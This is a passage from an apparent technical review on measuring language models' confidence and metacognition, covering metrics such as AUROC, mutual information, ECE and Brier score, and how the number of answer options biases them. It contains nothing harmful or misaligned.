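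*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) proposed this measure for psychology experiments as an alternative to meta-d′. It doesn't assume normal distributions or equal spreads. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that is more confident when it is right and one that is more confident when it is wrong. If the model in the table swapped its labels, so that its right answers mostly had low confidence, mutual information would still be 0.185 bits. The problem would show up in type-2 d′, which would be −1.37, and in AUROC, which would be 0.25.

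The measure also depends on the number of confidence levels. It rises when someone uses a finer scale well, which Dayan regards as an advantage because a person who can tell an 82% chance from an 88% chance knows more than one who can't. But this complicates comparisons between answer formats, because a model may use three confidence values on one test and twenty on another. A researcher should therefore sort the values from both tests into the same number of groups.

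Small samples also inflate mutual information, because chance patterns look like real ones. Suppose confidence has eight levels and no connection with correctness. A sample of 100 answers would still show about 0.05 bits on average, while 5,000 answers would show about 0.001. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers, which breaks any real connection, and recalculating the mutual information. They average the results of many shuffles to estimate the inflation, then subtract it from the original figure. Cacioli used eight levels and 2,000 shuffles.

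The corrected data for TriviaQA, after a revision of how the answers were graded, are as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Normalised information | 95% interval | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.282 to 0.322 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.244 to 0.284 | 0.833 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.189 to 0.226 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.135 to 0.170 | 0.760 |

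Confidence removed about twice as much uncertainty for the base version of Llama 3 as for Gemma 2, the most accurate of the four models. AUROC gives the same ranking, both here and on Natural Questions, a second set of freeform questions.

The ranking was less stable. The paper describes Gemma 2 as the least informative model on both question sets, but its table shows that Mistral had the lowest value on Natural Questions, 0.085 compared with Gemma 2's 0.108.

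Cacioli also tested how much accuracy each model would gain by answering only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. The base version of Llama 3 gained 26.3 percentage points, the instruction-trained version 24.4 and Gemma 2 17.4, with Mistral between the last two. Normalised information ranks the models in the same order. This is encouraging, but two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24. Both measures are also calculated from the same answers and confidence values, so some agreement is built in. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a similar comparison in earlier work as close to circular for this reason.

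A model's gain also depends on how large a gain was possible. The base version of Llama 3 would have gained 47.8 points if all of its right answers had been in the more confident half, and the instruction-trained version would have gained 41.6. The base version achieved 55% of its possible gain and the instruction-trained version 59%, so the instruction-trained version ranks higher by this measure even though it gained fewer points.

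### The price of portability

These measures work in every format because they don't depend on how the model arrived at its answer. For the same reason, they can't remove the effect of task difficulty, which the M-ratio was meant to do. The table below adds type-2 d′ and normalised information to the last section's figures for an ideal observer.

| Task d′ | AUROC | Type-2 d′ | Normalised information | M-ratio |
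|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.97 | 0.32 | 1 |

For type-2 d′, high confidence begins one standard deviation from the criterion, while the other measures use finely graded confidence. All three portable measures rise steeply as the task gets easier, and normalised information increases more than fivefold.

Normalising the measure, by dividing by the total uncertainty, adjusts for how often the model is right but not for how much evidence it had. The adjustment for accuracy is also incomplete. If the model in the 100-answer table became 95% accurate but gave high confidence to the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, type-2 d′ and AUROC would not change, but normalised information would fall from 0.19 to 0.14. If every answer is right, the total uncertainty is zero and the measure is undefined.

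Dayan's second way to normalise does account for difficulty, by dividing the observed information by the amount an ideal observer with the same d′ would supply. In data from 20 people at three levels of difficulty, this version closely followed the M-ratio and largely evened out the differences between levels. But it requires the d′ of the original task, so it has the same problem as the M-ratio with ten options or freeform answers.

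An experiment can sometimes control for difficulty when the measure doesn't. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini to state better confidence levels and tested it on new questions before and after training. The tests covered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, school mathematics problems with numerical answers (GSM8K), and freeform trivia.

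| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K (number) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA (freeform) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Accuracy changed by only about one percentage point on average, so the rise in AUROC can't be due to the questions becoming easier for the model. Normalised information showed the same pattern. Differences between rows can't be attributed to format alone, because the tests also differ in subject and difficulty. Before training, for example, AUROC was 0.52 on MMLU-Pro and 0.75 on TriviaQA.

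Regression is another option if the researcher knows how hard each question is. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) used medical cases in which the strength of the evidence varied. Confidence was still 5.15 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after adjustment for evidence strength, information quality and prompt wording, so the clarity of the case did not fully explain the link between confidence and correctness. Few benchmarks record the difficulty of each question, and a regression can adjust only for the factors it includes.

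### Does the DMC framework depend on format?

The DMC framework from the last section turns multiple-choice questions into two-way choices and produces a score much like the M-ratio. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pair each question's right option with each of its wrong options and present every pair in both orders.

Using all the wrong options avoids choosing one, but the number of options still affects the result. A four-option question becomes six two-way questions, and a ten-option question becomes 18. If the number of options varies within a question set, the questions with the most options would therefore count most. Adding obviously wrong options would also add easy pairs, and mixing easy and hard items can inflate an M-ratio. A freeform question has no wrong options to pair unless someone writes them.

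The main evidence for DMC is its stability across subjects. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on eight datasets, including mathematics, medicine and business ethics. When the model stated its confidence, its DMC score was between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight. The standard deviation across datasets was about 1% of the mean, compared with 40% for the Brier score, 63% for ECE and 73% for AUROC. All eight datasets were in two-way form by then, so the experiment couldn't show whether DMC is also stable across answer formats.

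This comparison probably overstates how much better DMC is than the other measures. A rough calculation suggests that, with several hundred two-way questions, sampling error alone should move such a ratio by around 0.1 from one dataset to the next. The reported scores differ by less than a tenth of that, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The 73% figure for AUROC is also puzzling. If all eight AUROCs were between 0.5 and 1, their standard deviation could not exceed about 38% of their mean, so either some were far below 0.5 or the figure was calculated differently. DMC may well still correct for difficulty on two-way questions, as the M-ratio largely does.

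### How many errors are needed?

AUROC, type-2 d′ and mutual information all compare right answers with wrong ones, so the smaller group limits their precision. For an accurate model, the smaller group is the wrong answers. The table below uses a standard approximation for a test of 250 questions and a true AUROC of 0.75.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Width of the 95% interval for AUROC |
|---|---|---|
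| 60% | 100 | 0.12 |
| 92% | 20 | 0.19 |
| 98% | 5 | 0.35 |

More right answers hardly help. With 20 errors and ten times as many right answers, the interval would narrow only from 0.19 to 0.17.

This limit affected *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which asked 33 models up to 1,500 four-option questions each from MMLU, divided equally among six subject areas, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The 198 combinations of model and subject area had a median of 20 errors. The median interval for AUROC was 0.20 wide, close to the figure in the table above, and 36% of the intervals were wider than 0.25. Twenty-eight combinations had fewer than ten errors, and one model's AUROC of 0.82 in the humanities depended on three wrong answers.

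AUROC estimates were more stable when they were based on more errors. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87 between the halves, but the median correlation for a single model's pattern across the six subject areas was only 0.16. Averaged over all 33 models, AUROC was highest in applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest in formal reasoning and natural science (both 0.66), and this broad pattern held when the questions were resampled. The data therefore support claims about subject differences averaged across models, but not a claim that a particular model's confidence separates right from wrong answers better in law than in physics.

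Filling in missing confidence values can distort AUROC. The study's first version reported an AUROC of 0.53 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, but the software had found no confidence level in 980 of the 1,500 responses and filled in 50. Without those responses, AUROC was 0.80, although the remaining 518 were not a random sample of the test.

*Screen Before You Interpret* describes a screen for deciding whether a set of confidence ratings is worth analysing. Cacioli gave 20 models 452 two-option questions and asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The screen checks whether a model keeps nearly all of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. To pass, a model must have none of these faults and must keep right answers at a measurably higher rate than wrong ones.

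The first fault, blanket confidence, takes many errors to establish. The screen requires that a model keep at least 95% of its wrong answers and that the lower end of the 95% interval be above 90%. Meeting both conditions takes at least 35 errors if the model keeps every wrong answer, 71 if it keeps 97% of them, and 139 if it keeps 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers (96%), but the interval extended down to 80%, so the result was "indeterminate".

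Fifteen of the 20 models passed, four were indeterminate and one failed. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six models received their original verdict at least 90% of the time. Verdicts also varied in simulations, where a model that keeps 97% of all its answers, right or wrong, failed the screen 30% of the time with 40 errors and 91% of the time with 150.

For confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, whether a model passes also depends on where the researcher divides high confidence from low. Type-2 d′ can depend on this choice too. In the MMLU study, 24 of the 33 models failed with the line at 50, because they rarely gave a lower confidence even when they were wrong. With the line at 90 or 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 passed. Cacioli recommends choosing the line in advance, preferably at the level a real application would use.

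Accurate models on easy multiple-choice tests are therefore the hardest to measure. A model with 95% accuracy needs 700 questions to produce 35 errors and 2,780 to produce 139. DeepSeek-R1 made only six errors on the 452 two-option questions, so at that rate it would need about 2,600 questions for 35 errors and 10,500 for 139. Listing the options reduces the number of errors further, because models sometimes guess right on questions they can't answer. Very hard tests produce too few right answers instead. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam right, which leaves only about 68 to compare with the wrong ones.

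More wrong answers would make each estimate more precise, but results from different tests still wouldn't be interchangeable. Twenty models took both the keep-or-withdraw test and the MMLU test, and the rank correlation between their AUROCs on the two was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 failed the screen because it withdrew 95% of its right answers, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed the screen but had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 on MMLU.

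Half of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors on the keep-or-withdraw test, which makes their results on it noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Noise in the MMLU results is unlikely to be the main reason, since the models' AUROCs on two different samples of MMLU questions had a correlation of 0.88. The keep-or-withdraw test also differed from the MMLU test in its questions, its number of options (two instead of four), and how it asked for confidence. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking, and their effects can't be separated with these data.

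## How does the number of options change the scores?

Blind guesses are right more often when a question lists fewer options, and these lucky guesses alone can change AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. For example, suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly with high confidence, and picks an option at random with low confidence on the rest. With k options, 1/k of the guesses are right.

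### Lucky guesses lower AUROC

Every wrong answer is a guess and has low confidence. The right answers are a mixture of known answers, which make up a share p of all answers, and lucky guesses, which make up (1 − p)/k. A known answer always has higher confidence than a wrong one, while a lucky guess ties with it and counts half. This gives

AUROC = [p + (1 − p)/(2k)] / [p + (1 − p)/k].

| Share of answers known | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | Freeform |
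|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The freeform column assumes that a blind guess is never right. In the 50% row, the model answers the same questions without guessing in every column, and its confidence perfectly separates those answers from its guesses. Its AUROC still rises from 0.83 with two options to 1 in freeform, because lucky guesses cause the entire shortfall below 1. If L is the share of right answers that are lucky guesses, the formula simplifies to 1 − L/2. In this row, L is 1/3 with two options, 1/5 with four and 1/11 with ten.

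Real models are less sure of what they know. Let A be the probability that a known answer has higher confidence than a guess, with ties counting half. Then

AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − L)(A − 0.5),

so luck pulls the score towards 0.5 however good or bad the underlying discrimination is. If A is 0.8 and the model knows half the answers, AUROC is 0.70 with two options, 0.74 with four, 0.77 with ten and 0.80 with none.

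Vuorre and Metcalfe made this argument about tests of people in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (2021). They imagine two students taking a ten-question test with four options per question. Both students can tell exactly which answers they know, but one knows two and the other knows six. With the expected number of lucky guesses, the formula gives the first student an AUROC of 0.75 and the second 0.93. In six mathematics experiments, better students also seemed better at judging their own answers, but none of the trends was significantly steeper than guessing alone would produce.

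Vuorre and Metcalfe then asked 100 people 120 general knowledge questions. Each question appeared at random with either two options or a box for a typed answer. People got 41% of the typed answers and 72% of the two-option answers right. Converted to AUROC, discrimination was about 0.85 for typed answers and 0.69 for two-option ones. The formula predicts similar results. If people knew 41% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, they would get about 70% right with two options, and AUROC would fall from 0.85 to about 0.70.

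### Does AUROC depend on accuracy?

Researchers often choose AUROC because they expect it to be unaffected by the share of answers that are right. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, recommends it for comparing settings with different ratios of right to wrong answers. Kumaran likewise calls it "invariant to the marginal class rate".

The claim is true as long as the distribution of confidence among right answers and the distribution among wrong answers both stay the same. They did in the last section's example, where a model's accuracy rose to 95%. Cutting the number of options breaks this condition, because it adds low-confidence answers to the right answers.

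The table also shows that AUROC has no fixed relation to accuracy. AUROC rises as accuracy rises from 40% to 85% down the four-option column, but it also rises as accuracy falls from 75% to 50% across the 50% row. A correction based on accuracy alone would therefore be wrong for at least one of these comparisons.

This matters when a study compares AUROC for two different outcomes. Kumaran subtracts the AUROC for predicting whether an answer is right from the AUROC for predicting whether the model will later abstain, and treats a difference of 0.05 as the smallest that matters. Suppose the model in the 50% row abstains whenever it would have to guess. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, but lucky guesses lower its AUROC for predicting whether an answer is right. They alone produce a difference of 0.10 with four options, which is twice the threshold, and just under 0.05 with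 ten. With freeform answers, the difference is 0.

### Calibration and the cost of guessing

Calibration also changes with k, and whether it improves or worsens depends on the confidence the model reports when it guesses. The next table shows ECE for a model that knows half the answers and reports 100% confidence in those.

| Confidence when guessing | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | Freeform |
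|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1/k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To stay calibrated in every format, a model has to lower its confidence as options are added, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. A model that always reports 50% when it guesses is perfectly calibrated with two options but increasingly overconfident with more. If it always reports 0% instead, it is underconfident with two options and perfectly calibrated only on freeform questions, which list no options.

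The people in Vuorre and Metcalfe's experiment adjusted their confidence only partway. It averaged 49% for typed answers, 8 points above their accuracy, and 65% for two-option answers, 7 points below. These percentages are approximate because people marked their confidence on a slider without numbers, but the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence is what the guessing argument predicts.

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) varied the number of options up to 60. For each fact, they had the model score one statement per option, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and used the highest as the model's confidence. Each added option therefore lowers the probabilities of the others.

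Confidence and accuracy both fell as the number of options grew. In next-word prediction models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so calibration error shrank. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell faster at first and the error grew. For larger models, the error levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

Kissling and colleagues conclude that more options lead to better calibration. But the models themselves didn't change with the number of options, so the improvement doesn't mean they became more aware of what they knew. A comparison of two datasets supports this. Calibration errors were much higher on the dataset with four options per question than on the other, which had more options on average. When they cut the second dataset to five options, the gap nearly disappeared. A model with 49.0% accuracy on one dataset then had a calibration error of 0.33, and a different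 model with 49.3% accuracy on the other had an error of 0.323.

### Why the Brier score needs a baseline

A model that knows nothing can still be perfectly calibrated by reporting 1/k on every question. Its expected Brier score is

(1/k)(1 − 1/k),

which is 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.09 for ten. It approaches 0 for freeform answers, where the model would report almost no confidence and almost always be wrong. A score of 0.15 is therefore better than informed ignorance on a four-option test and worse than it on a ten-option one.

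ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, use this baseline. They wrote 200 private four-option questions in four categories: spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, finding a particular word in a well-known text, and facts the model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and stated their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than the baseline of 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

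A perfectly calibrated model can score worse than the baseline. For example, the model in the first section that gave every answer 60% confidence, and was right 60% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.24. The same holds at any accuracy between 25% and 75%, because it is harder to predict whether each answer is right than it is for a blind guesser, who is wrong three times out of four. This doesn't explain Flash-Lite's 0.367, since a model that reported 50% for every answer would score 0.25 regardless of its accuracy.

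*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on prediction-market questions, uses a different baseline. Its Brier skill score measures the improvement over a forecaster who always reports the overall share of positive outcomes. Applied to right and wrong answers, with a as the accuracy, the score is

1 − Brier score / [a(1 − a)].

The choice of baseline changes how Gemini 3.1 Pro compares with the human volunteer who also took Confidence Bench. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.103 for Gemini and 0.105 for the volunteer, but Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. The skill score is about 0.28 for Gemini and 0.50 for the volunteer. By this measure the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative, but one person with internet access and a minute per question is weak evidence about people in general.

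The guessing baseline works better than the model's own accuracy for comparing tests with different numbers of options. The calibrated model that knows half the answers has a Brier score of 0.125 with two options, 0.094 with four and 0.045 with ten, which is exactly half the guessing baseline each time. But its skill score against its own accuracy rises from 0.33 to 0.60 to 0.82, although its knowledge hasn't changed. Neither method puts freeform answers on the same scale, because their guessing baseline is 0, which the model can't improve on.

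### Tests that mix different numbers of options

Another problem arises when a single test mixes questions with different numbers of options. Suppose a model performs at chance and reports 25% confidence on 100 four-option questions and 10% on 100 ten-option questions.

| | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 25 | 75 |
| Ten options | 10% | 10 | 90 |

The model is perfectly calibrated. Within each group, all its confidence values are equal, so AUROC is 0.5. Across the whole test, there are 35 × 165 = 5,775 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 25 × 90 = 2,250 pairs and the lower in 10 × 75 = 750. The remaining 2,775 are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (2,250 + 1,387.5) / 5,775, or about 0.63, which is above 0.5 only because the model's confidence depends on the number of options.

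Pooling can also hide poor calibration. If the model's confidence were 17.5% for every answer, equal to its overall accuracy, its pooled ECE would be 0. It would still be underconfident by 7.5 points on the four-option questions and overconfident by 7.5 points on the ten-option ones.

MMLU-Pro mixes questions with different numbers of options. Wang and colleagues report an average of 9.47 options per question, so the 17% of questions with fewer than ten must average about seven. A model that guessed at random and reported a confidence of 1/k, where k is the number of options, would have a pooled AUROC of roughly 0.53 to 0.55, depending on how the option counts below ten are distributed. This bias is small, but it matters when two models differ by a few hundredths. *I-CALM* (2026), which describes MMLU-Pro as having 4 to 10 options, scores GPT-4o mini's confidence on 7,870 of its questions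 with the Brier score and ECE. The chance level of both metrics depends on the number of options.

Question difficulty can raise a pooled AUROC in the same way, as the *Jeopardy* results in the first section suggested. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions, each answered ten times. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a confidence score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC for each question separately is 0.5. In the paper's tests of five models on mathematics and science questions, token-probability measures were consistently better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at identifying the right answers to a given question.

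Pooled scores are still useful for a system that handles lists of several lengths, because it can reasonably place more trust in answers chosen from short lists. But a pooled score depends on the mixture of questions as well as the model, so a test with a different mixture would give a different result.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate score for each number of options. For AUROC, a researcher can also count only the pairs in which both questions have the same number of options, which returns the know-nothing model's score to 0.5. But the groups can be small. A random sample of 500 MMLU-Pro questions would contain about 85 with fewer than ten options, spread over several list lengths, and some of those groups would have very few right answers or very few wrong ones. Separate scores also don't remove the effect of lucky guesses, so an AUROC from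 four-option questions still isn't comparable with one from ten-option questions.

A second remedy is to rescale each confidence value c so that guessing becomes 0 and certainty stays at 1:

rescaled confidence = (c − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Rescaling turns a confidence of 40% into 0.20 with four options and 0.33 with ten. The same formula works for accuracy, and in the lucky-guess model it recovers p exactly. Rescaled confidence no longer estimates the chance of being right, so a researcher can't use it directly in ECE or the Brier score. It can also be negative, as when a model reports 10% on a four-option question. When every question has the same number of options, rescaling doesn't change AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

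The third remedy uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the last section. The entropy H of the model's probabilities over the k options is at most log k, so 1 − H/log k runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. Calculating this requires a probability for every option, which a single stated percentage doesn't provide. Neither this measure nor rescaled confidence can be calculated for a freeform answer unless someone supplies a value for k.

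The two formulas agree when a model knows nothing, but not when it has partial knowledge.

| What the model can rule out | Chance of being right | Rescaled confidence | 1 − H/log k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, 4 options | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, 10 options | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| All but two of 4 options | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All but two of 10 options | 50% | 0.44 | 0.70 |

In the last two rows, the model chooses between two candidates and has the same chance of being right. Both formulas still give the ten-option answer a higher value because the model has ruled out more options. Pooling the adjusted values therefore removes one artificial difference between list lengths but may introduce another.

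### Listed options and effective options

All of these corrections use the number of options on the page, but accuracy when guessing depends on how many the model treats as plausible. If a model rules out Golden Gate in the Rosenblatt question, it guesses among three options and is right 33% of the time. If it reports 25% confidence, it will look underconfident. The effective number of options can be defined as 1 divided by the share of guesses that are right, which is 3 here.

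In Vuorre and Metcalfe's mathematics data, the effective number of options depends on who is answering. At the lowest level of confidence on four-option problems, the weakest third of students were right 24.6% of the time, the middle third 32.1% and the strongest third 40%. These rates correspond to about 4, 3 and 2.5 effective options. The stronger students may have ruled out some of the options, or they may have been underconfident in answers they partly knew.

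Something similar probably happened on the unknowable questions in Confidence Bench. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that high-performing models tended to fall back on 25% confidence even though they were right far more often than that. A model that can't know the colour of a particular kiosk may still know which colours are common for kiosks. If so, the models were underconfident because they based their confidence on the listed number of options when the effective number was lower.

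If most guessers choose a tempting wrong option, however, they are right less than 1/k of the time, and the effective number of options is higher than the listed number. Vuorre and Metcalfe cite an earlier study of five-option questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in which people's least confident answers were right less than 20% of the time. This result is also evidence against the assumption that people guess at random.

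*CLEAR* (2026) tested models on medical questions with different numbers of wrong options. Its results show how much of the effect of adding options can be explained by lucky guesses alone. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the MedQA exam questions, with rescaled accuracy added.

| Options | Accuracy | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 68.3% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 62.1% | 0.49 |
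| 5 | 56.8% | 0.46 |

If the lucky-guess model were right, and the language model either knew an answer or guessed at random, rescaled accuracy would be the same in every row. It falls from 0.55 to 0.46, so the extra options must also have drawn the language model away from some answers it would otherwise have got right. The signal detection formula from the section on two-way measures predicts too large a drop. Starting from the two-option result, it predicts about 57% accuracy with four options, while the lucky-guess model predicts 66%. The actual figure is 62%, about halfway between the two.

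Adding many more wrong options lowers scores only slightly when those options are easy to dismiss. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) kept 30 target items fixed and changed only the wrong options and their order. With wrong options from lower difficulty levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.5% with four options and 98.1% with a hundred, while the Korean model A.X-4.0 dropped from 97.7% to 95.1%. Going from four options to a hundred therefore doesn't make the answers 25 times as hard to guess, although the effect of guessing is hard to see when scores are this close to 100%.

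The effect also depends on the task. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared five-option and eleven-option versions of the same questions. On school mathematics problems, the number of options made no significant difference to how often GPT-4o and the Llama models chose the right one. On a set of simple reasoning puzzles, it made a significant difference for every model. The mathematics results may have changed less because a model can calculate the answer and then find it in the list, largely ignoring the other options.

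No standard method yet measures the effective number of options in a benchmark. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) comes close by identifying "informative" wrong options, meaning those that models of different ability choose at different rates. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of them per question, and many recent ones average more than one. The count misses plausible wrong options that strong and weak models choose at the same rate. Still, it shows that models don't spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, contrary to what the random-guessing model assumes.

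### Training models on four and ten options

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested ten small open models on MMLU-Pro and a set of arithmetic problems, each in a four-option and a ten-option version, and on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions. The models had to estimate their chance of being right before answering, without working through the problem first.

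Yax and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability a model gave to the right option, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. A model that gives four options equal probability scores 0.25, whereas ordinary grading would mark its answer right or wrong by chance.

They trained each model on one version at a time, adding a small component that reads a confidence value from the model's internal activity. They held out whole topics for testing. On those topics, the percentages the models stated before training had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the rise may come from the change in method, because the first figure uses written percentages and the second uses the trained component.

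On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, where the test topics were unlike the training topics, the trained confidence tracked the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. Yax and colleagues define consistency as 1 − H/log k, the entropy measure described above. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model overestimated its accuracy most on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its accuracy on many of these was close to 0, but its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options.

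On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence instead followed accuracy more closely than consistency. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic took the science and medical tests, their confidence went back to following consistency. Yax and colleagues infer that the models learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question and otherwise relied on how concentrated their answers were. This reliance makes confident errors on unfamiliar topics hard to detect.

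The table directly compares accuracy with four and ten options, averaged over the ten models on the test topics before confidence training. Rescaled accuracy has again been added.

| Questions | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 10 options | Rescaled, 4 options | Rescaled, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.5% | 34.6% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic | 42.5% | 21.9% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

As with the medical questions, accuracy fell by more than luck can explain. Each added arithmetic option was designed to be hard to rule out. For most problems, the wrong answers had the same first and last digits as the right one.

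The experiment provides less evidence about how the number of options affects confidence, because the correlations of 0.04 and 0.73 are averages over all five versions. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic did track accuracy on both the four-option and the ten-option problems, which suggests that this ability carries over between list lengths. But a correlation doesn't measure whether confidence is too high or too low overall. A model that learned to report 25% when guessing among four options, and still reported 25% with ten, would be overconfident by 15 points on every guess among ten, with no effect on its correlation.

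The ten-option version of MMLU-Pro also appears to include questions with fewer options. It contains 11,539 questions, but only about 10,000 in the original have ten options, so at least 1,500 or so must have fewer. The consistency formula divides by log 10 for every question, so a model split evenly among the options of a seven-option question would get a consistency of 0.15 instead of 0. This probably has little effect on the results, but dividing by the logarithm of each question's own number of options would avoid the error.

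### People become more confident with more options

In people, confidence can rise with the number of options even when accuracy doesn't. Zheng, Haddara and Rahnev (2025), in *Confidence increases with number of alternatives in a digit categorization task*, showed 200 people blurred handwritten digits and asked them to choose among two, four or eight possibilities and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the noise in the images separately for each condition to keep accuracy about the same.

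| Alternatives | Accuracy | Average confidence | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.21 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 64% | 2.43 | 0.59 |

If confidence had reflected the chance of being right, it would have stayed roughly level. The last column, which isn't part of the study, suggests one reason it rose. Guessing helps less with eight alternatives, so people had to recognise more of the digits to reach the same accuracy, and the images were presumably clearer. Confidence would therefore rise if people were rating how well they could see the digit.

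That explanation doesn't fit a second experiment, in which people had to find the largest of two or three shapes. *The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions* reports that people were more confident when there was a third shape, even though it was much smaller than the other two and clearly wrong. The third shape left the effective number of options at two, so it should have made no difference to a guess. Both experiments show that confidence can depend on the number of listed options in ways that neither 1/k nor the effective number of options predicts. However, they tested perception in people, and language models may respond differently to a longer list.

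## How is confidence obtained with and without a list of options?

In the experiments on digits and shapes, the list of options changed the confidence that people reported. With language models, a change of format can also change how researchers calculate confidence. They calculate token-probability confidence one way for an option letter and another way for a written name, and the two results have different ranges. Sampling agreement also needs an extra step when there are no letters to count. Of the three measures, only verbalised confidence lets researchers use the same wording for every format.

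### Reading probabilities from option letters

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher ends the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the option letters at that point. Many models have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front. Kumaran and colleagues, who numbered their options, counted both versions of each number where the model's interface returned them.

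Suppose the tokens for A, B, C and D add up to 12%, 48%, 8% and 4%. The other 28% goes to tokens such as "The", which might begin a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four, 72%, gives B a confidence of 67%:

confidence = P(chosen letter) / Σ P(letter), summed over the k letters.

A model's confidence in an option can be read from the probability it gives to that option's letter. This probability can be normalised by dividing it by the total probability of all the option letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that the choice of whether to normalise changed expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared reading the probability of the letter alone with reading that of the letter and the space before it as one token. Including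 the space lowered ECE for most models, with up to a fourfold improvement for Gemma 3 4B, and changed which model ranked first on MMLU.

When the probabilities a model gives to the k option letters are normalised to add up to 1, the highest can't be below 1/k. The model's confidence in its top option is therefore at least 25% with four options and 10% with ten, whereas a percentage it states can be lower. On four-option questions with a tempting wrong option, a model may be right only 5% of the time, and its letter probabilities would then make it overconfident by at least 20 points.

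Temperature scaling can correct letter probabilities that are generally too high or too low. The model first produces a score z, called a logit, for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number τ before converting them to probabilities:

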